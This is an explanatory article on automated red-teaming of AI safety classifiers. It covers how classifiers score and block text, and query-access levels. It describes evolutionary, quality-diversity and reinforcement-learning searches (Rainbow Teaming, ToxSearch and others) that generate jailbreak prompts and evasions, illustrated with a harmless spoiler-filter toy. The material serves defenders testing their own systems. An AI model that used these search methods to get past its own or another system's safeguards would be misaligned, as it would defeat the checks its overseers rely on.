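# Automated search for behaviour that evades AI safety classifiers

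## What safety classifiers do and what it means to evade one

A safety classifier is a model that reads the messages between a user and an AI system and labels them as allowed or blocked. Developers run classifiers alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is unreliable by itself. Users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent. A separate classifier can still block the exchange when the model fails to refuse.

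Classifiers have gaps, and their owners want to find them before attackers do. Owners can authorize people to attack the system, which is called red-teaming. They can also use automated search, in which a program proposes attacks, records how the system responds and uses the results to propose better ones. Defenders now use evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning and AI agents for this search. Both methods look for evasions, and understanding what counts as one requires some knowledge of how classifiers work.

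### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A publisher might run a chatbot about a detective novel and want to keep it from revealing the murderer. A classifier could read the user's request, the bot's reply, or the whole exchange. The question "Who killed the colonel?" is suspicious by itself, but the reply "The gardener" is suspicious only when read with the question.

The classifier gives each text a score, here a number between 0 and 1, that estimates how likely the text is to involve a spoiler. The publisher picks a threshold, and the system blocks everything that scores above it. Suppose "Who killed the colonel?" scores 0.97, "Is the gardener a sympathetic character?" scores 0.40 and "Where is the novel set?" scores 0.02. The system would block the question about the gardener at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5.

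Blocking a harmless text is a false positive, and letting a harmful one through is a false negative. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the publisher needs a better classifier to reduce both.

Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 10 million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones would block 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be harmful. Catching the remaining five harmful requests would barely change that ratio, while halving the false-positive rate would prevent about 5,000 wrongful blocks.

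This is why operators measure false positive rates in hundredths of a percent. A classifier that must almost never flag innocent users has to let through a lot of slightly odd text, which is also why so many evasions exist.

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two generations of its classifiers in some detail. The first, presented in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), was built from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is permitted and what is restricted. (The publisher's might restrict naming the culprit and permit describing the setting.) A language model without safety training wrote requests to fit the rules, and then harmful and harmless replies to them. The team also translated and paraphrased this material and rewrote it in the style of known jailbreaks, so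 that the same content appeared in many forms. They added ordinary harmless text and trained the classifiers on all of it. When a new danger appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new data and retrain.

One classifier read the request and another read the reply. The second had to work while the reply was still appearing on the user's screen, so at every token (a word or piece of a word) it gave a new score predicting whether the complete reply would be harmful. Once a score crossed the threshold, the system stopped the reply. To set the two thresholds for the later of their two systems, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to rise by at most half a percentage point.

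The paper's two best-known results come from different systems, a prototype and a later version. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that works on a whole class of harmful requests with little change. The test was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours and submitted 113 reports, but no reported jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed. The later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, required 23.7% more computing and blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training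 data, compared with 14% without classifiers. Those figures come only from automated tests, and human red-teamers had not attacked that version.

People did get past a related early version of the classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got through all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and their average was 50.

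The design had the weakness shown in the gardener example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could spread harmful meaning across a request and its reply so that neither looked harmful alone. To fix this, the paper introduced an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

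They built a cascade to reduce the computation needed. The first stage uses little computation, screens everything, and passes only what looks suspicious to a more computationally intensive second stage. The first stage can raise more false alarms because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it takes a weighted sum of numbers the language model already computes internally for each token and turns it into a score.

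The probe has to score each token as it arrives, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. This mismatch affects any classifier that works on unfinished text. Two replies can open with the same innocent sentence before one of them becomes harmful, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 0.5 even though it is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted the training penalty towards the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger a block. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, where the final score combined the probe's score and the larger classifier's in nearly equal parts.

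Red-teamers attacked each system in turn. A "high-risk" find below is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk finds / attempts | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
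| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly uses far less compute than the exchange classifier, about a fortieth as much. Its gain in robustness is harder to measure. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced only three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The questions and the bounty terms also changed between rounds. The new system is probably harder to beat than the old one, but the counts are too small to show by how much.

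Anthropic's summary for general readers gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper's figure covers all queries. The two rates are practically the same when harmful requests are as rare as in the calculation above.

### The safety margin

A refusal rate of 0.05% is a choice, and Anthropic made a different one for Claude Fable 5, a more dangerous model it launched in June 2026. At launch, the model's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competitor's model. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which made false positives less annoying than flat refusals.

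Many of those false positives were deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. The margin was far wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier Claude model. The publisher could add a safety margin by lowering the threshold to 0.2. Innocent questions about the gardener would then be blocked, but a disguised question about the murder would have to look much more innocent to get through.

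In cybersecurity, harmful requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. The classifiers are meant to block the first two, but their safety margin also covers much of the low-risk dual use and some benign use, such as ordinary debugging.

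A developer can also narrow the margin without changing the threshold, by training the classifier to make finer distinctions. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, two months later, the company had rewritten the constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Anthropic still offers one underlying model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

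### Two conditions for an evasion

Because of the margin, an exchange can get past a classifier without doing harm. It counts as an evasion only if it also results in the harm that the classifier was built to stop.

In older research, the second condition was met automatically. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an evasion attack as one that changes how a model classifies a sample, often by altering the sample very slightly. If a few stickers make a road-sign detector miss a stop sign, the sign is still a stop sign. When a classifier guards a language model, the altered text also goes to the language model, which may misinterpret it. Someone who garbles a question about the colonel until the classifier passes it may get a reply about military ranks.

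Cunningham and colleagues measured how much disguising a request lowers the quality of a model's answers. They took two attacks that had worked against the older classifiers and applied them to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but it got 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The loss differed considerably between the two attacks, and the team expected that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

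A request from inside the safety margin fails the second condition in another way. If someone gets the system to do a routine debugging task that it would normally block, the classifier has made a mistake by its own rules, but no harm follows. Anthropic classes the Fable 5 bypasses reported by the end of June 2026 this way, though it was judging its own product. Evasion also depends on what a classifier is meant to catch. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers are not meant to catch scams without malware, so a scam letter that passes them does not evade them, however harmful it is.

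For a search program, the two conditions conflict. A program rewarded only for getting past the classifier will accumulate harmless text and nonsense, which pass easily. It also needs a judge, either a model or a person, to decide whether the output is harmful and how serious the harm is.

### What the searcher can see

How a program can search depends on what each attempt returns. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can do little more than send queries, with a range of gray-box cases in between. Whether a query returns the score or only the label greatly affects how a black-box attacker can search.

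A program with access to the model's internals can calculate which small changes to an input would lower the score fastest. This works most directly on images, where a pixel can be made slightly darker. Text has no such small steps between one word and another, so the calculation only suggests which replacements to try.

A program that sees only the classifier's score can still tell whether each change to a message helped. A message of 20 words, each with ten acceptable wordings, has 10^20 possible versions. If each word adds a separate amount to the score, the program can try all ten wordings of the first word, keep the one with the lowest score, and do the same for each remaining word, finishing after about 200 queries. Real classifiers read words in context, so a real search takes longer and can get stuck.

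A searcher who sees only "blocked" or "allowed" loses that guidance. If the threshold is 0.5, a message whose score drops from 0.97 to 0.55 is still blocked, just like one whose score never moved. The searcher is then close to guessing, and success depends on the query budget, the number of requests the search may send. If one guess in 100,000 works, a budget of 1,000 queries gives about a 1% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000 queries. Black-box attackers can get around this by developing an attack on another model that they fully control and then trying it on the real one. Vassilev and colleagues note that neural networks remain vulnerable even to attackers who see only labels.

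A developer could withhold the label as well, but that also disadvantages honest users. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that reduced the model's abilities for people developing frontier language models, without any sign that they had acted. *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (The News International, 2026) reports that critics called this "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologized two days after the launch.

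Defenders searching their own system can use every level of access. White-box search helps them estimate the worst case, while label-only search comes closer to what an outsider could manage. Most tests fall between the two. Sharma and colleagues told their red-teamers which answers had passed the grading, which a real attacker without expertise would struggle to work out. One of Anthropic's internal evaluations for Fable 5 gave an automated red-teamer 400 turns per task and let it restart or rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. An outsider who repeatedly triggers the classifiers takes more of a risk, because Anthropic also looks for jailbreak attempts after the fact. The company doubts that it can rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. In effect, it is trying to make attackers need more queries than they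 can safely send.

### Why a list of known attacks is not enough

Developers test each new classifier by replaying a collection of known jailbreaks, which takes much less effort than searching for new ones. These static tests are good for catching a classifier that has got worse, but they are poor at predicting how well it will withstand attackers. Before one release in 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, which gave about 10,000 test cases. The system blocked 99.7% of them, so about 30 got through. Although an ordinary user would be unlikely to stumble on one of those, an attacker would keep trying until one worked and then keep using it.

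Tests that use recorded attacks also tend to overstate how well new classifiers work. In the same round of tests, Anthropic replayed successful attacks that people had developed against an early version of its classifiers. An older system blocked 93.1% of them and the release candidate blocked 98.3%. But nobody had developed those attacks against the release candidate, and an attacker working against it would have looked for different ones. The safeguards report warns that red-teamers will probably adapt as classifiers become common. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers in the wider field have repeatedly published defences after testing them against weak attackers, and that stronger attackers have then broken them. They call for adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the defence and changes its attempts in response.

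Human red-teaming is adaptive, but its results depend on who takes part and for how long. An external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage cascade, bounty hunters found no single jailbreak that got every question answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report this in a footnote and say it took substantial effort and automated tools.

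## Evolutionary search: mutation, selection and diversity

An evolutionary search starts with a handful of attempts, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies, keeps the best and repeats. It can treat the target (the system under test) as a black box if it can turn each response into a numerical score, called the attempt's fitness.

### The loop

```
population = starting attempts, each with its fitness
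repeat until the query budget runs out:
    parents  = the fittest attempts in population
    children = crossovers and mutations of parents
    for each child:
        send it to the target
        fitness = score from the judge (and the filter, if visible)
    population = the fittest of parents and children
```

The starting attempts usually come from a public collection of harmful questions, though a language model can also write them. Mutation changes one attempt, for instance by swapping a word. Crossover combines parts of two attempts into a new one. Random edits mostly produce gibberish, so newer programs use a language model, called the attacker model, for both mutation and crossover, with an instruction such as "rephrase this question".

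Fitness has to reflect both conditions for an evasion, so both the filter and a judge score the result. Most of the published experiments below use the same loop to attack a language model's own refusals, with no separate classifier in the target. Many of them use a safety classifier as the judge, which limits what they can find, because a harmful reply receives no credit if the judge fails to recognize it.

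### Two generations by hand

Suppose the publisher of the detective novel also runs a readers' forum, with a filter that stops posts from giving away the murderer. Six yes/no features describe a post, and the filter adds up their weights:

- names the gardener: +4
- uses the word "killer": +3
- mentions the colonel: +2
- hints at the gardener (the muddy boots): +1
- asks a question: −1
- chats about the weather: −1

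The filter blocks every post that scores above 4. A separate judge checks whether the post still tells a reader who did it. The post must point to the gardener, by name or by hint, and to the crime, through the word "killer" or a mention of the colonel. A post that fails this check gets a fitness of 0. Any other post gets 10 minus its filter score, so a fitness of 6 or more means the post evaded the filter.

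In each generation, the two fittest posts produce four children. Two come from crossover, in which the program cuts both parents' feature lists at the same random point and swaps the ends. The other two are copies of the parents with one feature flipped.

| Post | Origin | Features | Filter score | Does its job? | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | name, killer, colonel | 9 | yes | 1 |
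| 2 | start | name, colonel, weather | 5 | yes | 5 |
| 3 | start | killer, colonel, hint | 6 | yes | 4 |
| 4 | start | question, weather | −2 | no | 0 |
| 5 | crossover of 2 and 3 | name, colonel, hint | 7 | yes | 3 |
| 6 | crossover of 3 and 2 | killer, colonel, weather | 4 | no | 0 |
| 7 | mutation of 2 | name, colonel, question, weather | 4 | yes | **6** |
| 8 | mutation of 3 | colonel, hint | 3 | yes | **7** |
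| 9 | crossover of 8 and 7 | colonel, hint, question, weather | 1 | yes | **9** |
| 10 | crossover of 7 and 8 | name, colonel | 6 | yes | 4 |
| 11 | mutation of 7 | name, colonel, hint, question, weather | 5 | yes | 5 |
| 12 | mutation of 8 | colonel, hint, question | 2 | yes | **8** |

None of the starting posts is an evasion. Post 4 gets through the filter easily but conveys nothing to the reader. Posts 2 and 3 become the parents of the first generation. Their crossovers turn out badly, and post 6 passes the filter only because it no longer points to anyone. The two mutations, posts 7 and 8, are both evasions.

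In the second generation, crossover produces post 9, which combines the hint from one parent with both innocent-looking features from the other. Its filter score of 1 is the lowest possible for a post that reveals the murderer. Mutation alone would have needed two more steps to get there from post 8.

The filter blocks posts 1, 2 and 3, so if the program had used only the filter's label, it would have had to pick its first parents at random.

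### Why plain selection collapses

Posts 9 and 12 survive the second generation. They differ only in the weather they describe, and both hint at the gardener and mention the colonel. Post 7, which names the gardener outright, also evaded the classifier, but in a different way. The program discarded it because three other posts scored higher.

The gardener's name will not come back, because adding it to post 9 raises the filter score to 5 and the program would discard that child. Post 7 could not have improved enough to regain the lead, since flipping any one of its features makes it worse. Of the 64 possible posts, ten are evasions. They fall into three attack families, or groups of attempts based on the same idea: a name with the colonel, a hint with the colonel, and a hint with the word "killer". The search has settled on one family, and post 7 would still get through if the publisher now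 trained the filter to recognise muddy boots.

A larger population only delays the loss of diversity, because the descendants of whichever candidate leads early still take up more and more of the places. Shelar and Desell report that early versions of *ToxSearch*, an evolutionary search for prompts that make a chatbot abusive, used a fixed population size, quickly converged on a single topic and found no toxic replies.

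The attacker model can narrow the search even without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) asked language models to mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid, 300 times in a row, and accepted every valid result regardless of quality. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. The models mostly swapped details, such as left for right, inside the same few templates. A traditional operator that replaces random parts of a program did not converge in a comparable way. The percentages don't carry over to attack prompts, but a red-teamer who relies on a language model for all the variation should expect some of the same narrowing.

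### One elite per cell

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions that differ from one another, where plain selection looks for the single best. Several red-teaming programs use a version called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designer chooses a few features that ought to vary and divides their combinations into a grid of cells. Each cell holds the fittest candidate so far with that combination, known as its elite. A new candidate competes only with the occupant of its own cell:

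```
repeat until the query budget runs out:
    parent = a random elite from the grid
    child  = mutation of parent, scored as before
    cell   = the cell that matches the child's features
    if cell is empty or child is fitter than its elite:
        put child in cell
```

For the forum, the publisher could use two features: whether the post names the gardener or only hints at him, and whether it uses the word "killer". Sorting the same twelve posts into that grid, and leaving out the two that failed the judge, gives this:

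| | Uses "killer" | Avoids "killer" |
|---|---|---|
| Names the gardener | post 1 (fitness 1) | post 7 (fitness 6) |
| Only hints at him | post 3 (fitness 4) | post 9 (fitness 9) |

Post 7 survives because post 9 is in another cell. Post 3, which plain selection dropped after the first generation, also survives. One flip, removing the colonel, would lower its filter score from 6 to 4 and produce an evasion in the third family. In the top left cell, a post that names the gardener and uses "killer" scores 5 even with both innocent-looking features, so no search can find an evasion there.

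*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) scores such a grid with two numbers. Coverage is the share of cells that hold anything, and the QD-score is the sum of the fitness of all elites. The grid here has 100% coverage and a QD-score of 20. The two survivors of the plain search share a cell, so they would get 25% and 9. Coverage is easy to misread because a cell counts as covered even when its elite fails, and only two of the four cells here hold an evasion.

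Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that MAP-Elites needs many fitness evaluations, which here means many queries. A budget of 2,000 queries spread over 100 cells gives 20 tries per cell. This is workable because elites in different cells often have much in common, so a good attempt in one cell is a good starting point for its neighbours. Post 9, for example, got its innocent-looking features from the family that plain selection then discarded.

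### From Rainbow Teaming to RainbowPlus

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied quality-diversity search to attacks on language models. Its grid crossed ten categories of harm with ten styles of attack. In each round, the program drew a prompt from the grid and chose a different cell to target, favouring cells whose best prompt so far was weak. An attacker model then rewrote the prompt twice, first to fit the new category of harm and then to fit the new style.

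Choosing the cell beforehand meant that the program didn't have to classify each new prompt, and it kept the attacker model from neglecting whole categories. The judge compared the target's reply to the new prompt with the reply that the cell's current elite had obtained, and picked the more unsafe one. The team used comparison because language models agree with people more often when they compare two answers than when they grade one, and because a search can reach the top of a fixed scale, after which scores can't distinguish better candidates.

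After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against Meta's Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against two less guarded models. Attack success rate normally means the share of attempts, or of goals, that the judge counts as successful, but these percentages cover only the prompts left after the program discarded the weaker ones. The 92% therefore means that the search found a working prompt for nearly every combination in the grid. An average attempt during the search would have succeeded less often.

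The experiment also tested whether using prompts from neighbouring cells improves the search. The success rate was lower when the program wrote every prompt from scratch, or mutated prompts only within their own cells. Samvelyan and colleagues repeated the from-scratch comparison on a harmless task, searching for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong, with a grid of topics, question words and lengths. The full method filled 97% of the cells, with a mean fitness of 0.91. Writing each question from scratch filled 90%, with a mean of 0.79, and left gaps mainly among the short questions.

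A grid alone doesn't guarantee diversity, because slightly reworded versions of one strong prompt can fill several cells. Rainbow Teaming therefore rejected any child whose wording was too close to its parent's, about 24% of them. Turning this filter off raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but also raised a measure of overlap in wording between the grid's prompts from 0.42 to 0.79, so a defender who looked only at the success rate would have chosen the less diverse collection.

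Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria (2024) thought that Rainbow Teaming lost useful information because each new elite replaced the old one. In *Ruby Teaming*, they gave every cell a memory of its last three successful mutations, each with another model's critique of how well it had worked, and showed these to the attacker model. The success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was 74%, compared with 54% for their own rerun of Rainbow Teaming. Successes were also spread more evenly across the categories of harm, at 0.95 against 0.89 on an index where 1 is perfectly even. After 1,000 rounds, the success rate was 65% with a memory of three mutations, 62% with two and 49% with four. This pattern is odd enough that chance may have contributed to it.

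Toh and colleagues reached a success rate of 54% and could not reproduce the original result of over 90%. They attribute the gap mainly to their attacker model, which was a tenth the size of the original, but they also used a different judge and different categories. A success rate depends on the attacker model and the judge as much as on the target, so a defender who sees a low one should first ask how strong the attacker was.

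*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) replaces the rule of one elite per cell by keeping every prompt whose fitness exceeds a threshold. Fitness is the probability a judge model assigns to the reply being unsafe. The final grids held 6,370 to 10,418 prompts on average, depending on the target, instead of 100. Against Llama 3.1 8B, across six sets of starting prompts, 70% to 76% of the kept prompts worked, compared with 36% to 47% for Rainbow Teaming.

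Some of that gain may come from RainbowPlus making up to 20 candidates in each of its 1,000 rounds, while Rainbow Teaming ran for the same number of rounds with a design that calls for one. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score of about 0.84 for both methods, but they calculated RainbowPlus's score using only the best prompt in each cell, because comparing thousands of prompts with each other takes too much computing. It is therefore unclear whether the other 10,000 are new ideas or rewordings. On a standard set of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had an average success rate of 81% across twelve models, but only 6% on OpenAI's better-defended GPT-4.1 Nano, where a rival program reached 20.5%.

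The filled grid from a single MAP-Elites run can be an unreliable map of a target's weak spots. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites on four generations of Google's Gemma models, with 288 cells and three runs per model that differed only in their random seed. In the cybercrime category, the share of elites that worked against Gemma 2 was 11% in one run, 81% in another and 50% in the third. A defender who saw only the first of these runs would have concluded that Gemma 2 was fairly robust in this category.

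Evolution raised the overall success rate by between 8 and 22 percentage points over the starting prompts alone, depending on the model. Part of this gain comes from making more attempts, since each run scored about 10,000 candidates and kept the best in each cell, while the baseline sent each of 400 prompts once. *T-MAP* (2026) extends MAP-Elites from single prompts to the sequences of actions that AI agents take.

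### Species instead of a fixed grid

The designer of a grid has to know in advance which differences matter, because the search does not keep an attack that fits no cell. In several versions of ToxSearch, Shelar and Desell instead let the groups form during the search.

The original ToxSearch, which has no groups, starts with 100 harmful questions and uses one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite them and another to answer. Fitness is the answer's toxicity, scored from 0 to 1 by Google's Perspective API, a classifier for abusive language. To avoid early collapse onto one topic, the program treats every prompt within 30% of the best score so far as an elite, however many there are, so lower-scoring topics can survive.

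Shelar and Desell compared ten mutation operators and two kinds of crossover over ten runs. Small edits to single words used the search budget most efficiently. Replacing a word with its opposite produced an elite 6.3% of the time, and only 4.8% of its children were invalid, meaning that the attacker model had refused or ignored the instructions. Paraphrasing the whole prompt produced an elite 3.0% of the time, and 40% of its children were invalid. Showing the attacker model the ten best prompts so far and asking for a better one produced elites most often, 8.3% of the time, but 44% of its children were invalid.

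After correction for multiple comparisons, only one pair of operators differed reliably in how often they produced elites, but dozens of pairs differed in how much they wasted. Much of the ranking therefore reflects which instructions a safety-trained attacker model will follow, and a different attacker model could reorder it. For all twelve operators, the average child scored lower than the parents it was compared with. Most mutations lower the score, so progress comes from selecting the few that help.

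*Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) adds species to an evolutionary search over prompts, with the fittest member of each species as its leader. A new prompt joins the species with the nearest leader if that leader is close enough. Otherwise it goes into a reserve pool, where it can later start a new species. The distance measure gives 70% of the weight to the prompt's meaning and 30% to the kind of toxicity in the reply. Each species is limited to 25 members, and species with very similar leaders merge. A species stops supplying parents after seven generations of doing so without improving.

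Over five runs, the version with species reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 without them, and its prompts covered more topics. Each run ended with between 12 and 28 species. Typical scores hardly changed (the 95th percentile was about 0.30 in both versions), so the gain was in the highest scores. Shelar and Desell call these results preliminary.

The higher peak did not recur in a stricter test. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models*, gave ToxSearch, its species version and RainbowPlus the same budget of 1,000 scored prompts and ran each seven times. The peaks were comparable, and the species version's scores rose more slowly. Which method was more diverse depended on the measure. RainbowPlus's best prompts were further apart on average, while the species version's formed more separate clusters. The number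 of clusters is probably more useful to a defender who wants to know how many different weaknesses there are, provided that each cluster really is a different weakness.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) examines that proviso. Shelar and Desell compared two rules for deciding whether two prompts are alike. One compared the prompts' embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The other used a model to judge whether each prompt logically implied the other. They tried each rule with two ways of forming groups. The first grouped prompts by closeness to a leader, as before. The second linked chains of neighbours, so that A and C belong together if both are close to B, even when A and C have little in common.

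Chains built on logical implication produced a few huge species that mixed unrelated topics, while chains built on embeddings kept the species spread over the starting topics. Both reached the same best median fitness over ten runs, so fitness alone would not have revealed this difference. In every configuration, the best prompts grew more alike during the search, so separate niches evidently don't prevent convergence, at least within 2,000 evaluations. Shelar and Desell conclude that the number of species does not by itself establish diversity.

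### Whether the search finds anything new

A forum user could reveal the murderer by writing a post in which the first letters of the lines spell GARDENER. The toy search could not find this trick with plain selection, a grid or species, because none of its six features describes the first letters of lines. Real searches work on free text and have no such fixed limit, but in practice they start from someone's collection of prompts and move away from it in small steps.

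*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment*, a 2026 study, measured how much the pool of prompt pieces matters. It used genetic programming to evolve small programs that assemble prompts from these pieces, instead of evolving the text itself. Researchers have long used similar methods against malware detectors. The search promoted any piece that kept scoring well to a named building block for later rounds. The study reports six experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct that differed only in the pool. A hand-picked pool of 5,000 pieces led to 40 promotions, while a random pool of the same size led to none.

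So the contents of the pool mattered more than its size. The study did not vary mutation or selection, so it can't show whether the pool matters more than they do. The result still counts against the hope that evolution will invent attacks, because the person who picked the 5,000 pieces had already made part of the discovery, and the search then identified which pieces were useful. A much larger budget might have turned up something in the random pool, but a defender has to pay for every query.

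Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, tested novelty directly against the Perspective API, the classifier that ToxSearch also uses as its judge. They took online comments that people had labelled with five types of abuse, such as threats and insults, and held out one type at a time. Each method received 25 comments of the other types and had to produce abusive comments that the classifier let through. The team then counted how many of these also belonged to the held-out type. The methods were one-shot generators, not evolutionary searches, but they serve the same function as a mutation operator.

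Swapping words for synonyms fooled the classifier 6% to 20% of the time. A small language model trained to rewrite sentences fooled it 35% to 49% of the time, but its comments mostly stayed within the types of abuse it had started from. A third method prompted a large model to list types of abuse and then rewrite a comment towards one of them. It reached the held-out type more often than the small model did, but fooled the classifier less often. No more than 5.4% of any method's output both fooled the classifier and reached the held-out type, whichever type that was.

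With identity attacks held out, 21.6% of the third method's comments fooled the classifier and 26% were identity attacks. If the two were independent, about 5.6% of comments would do both, and 5.0% did. In this case, then, the new type of abuse was not much harder to get past the classifier. The generator didn't produce much of it, which suggests that asking more insistently for variety could help.

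Figures this small are unreliable because a language model was used to sort the comments by type, and its labels matched human labels only 76% to 86% of the time. Mislabelled comments could account for a good part of a 5% rate. The test was also easier than real discovery in one respect, because the threats and insults missing from the examples are common in any large language model's training data. An attack family that nobody has thought of would be missing from that data too.

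The generator in that experiment was Google's PaLM 2, which is now several generations old, and today's models may well do better. The more recent evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. The language models in Gurkan and colleagues' experiment kept returning to the same structures, and the best prompts in Shelar and Desell's latest runs grew more alike. For now, the best way for a defender to get an evolutionary search to cover a new attack family is to add an example to the starting population, such as one from a human red-teamer's report, and to give the family its own cell.

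## Reinforcement learning: training a model to find failures

Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself, whereas an evolutionary search leaves the model unchanged and stores what it finds in a population of prompts. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. A defender can then use the trained model to generate new attempts at any time, but training tends to make those attempts much less varied.

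### The training loop

The publisher of the detective novel could train a language model to write posts that get the murderer's identity past the forum's filter. In each round, the model writes a batch of posts. The program checks each post with the filter and judge from the evolutionary example, and gives a reward of 1 to an evasion and 0 to any other post. It then changes the model's weights so that every token of a rewarded post becomes slightly more likely and every token of an unrewarded one slightly less likely. The updated model writes the next batch.

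The size of each change depends on how the other attempts did. In a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization, the attacker writes several attempts at the same goal. To weight each attempt, the program subtracts the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of 16 with four successes, each success gets a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A lone success gets nearly 4, so a few lucky attempts have a lot of influence early in training, when successes are rare. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

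Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train an attacker against a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, with a classifier judging whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. When they prompted a model without this training to write 500,000 questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply. After training, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked well, so the attacker asked little else, a problem researchers call mode collapse.

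Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and added a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as effective and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

### Why the attempts collapse

With this penalty, the attacker trains towards the following objective:

```
maximize:  average reward − β × KL(attacker ‖ starting model)
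```

The KL divergence measures how far the attacker has moved from the starting model. Each attempt has a probability under the attacker and a probability under the starting model. The divergence is the average, over the attacker's attempts, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. β sets how strongly training penalises the divergence.

At the best possible attacker, moving a little probability from one attempt to another can't improve the total. That requires the reward minus β times the logarithm to be the same for every attempt, which gives:

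```
attacker's probability  ∝  starting probability × exp(reward / β)
```

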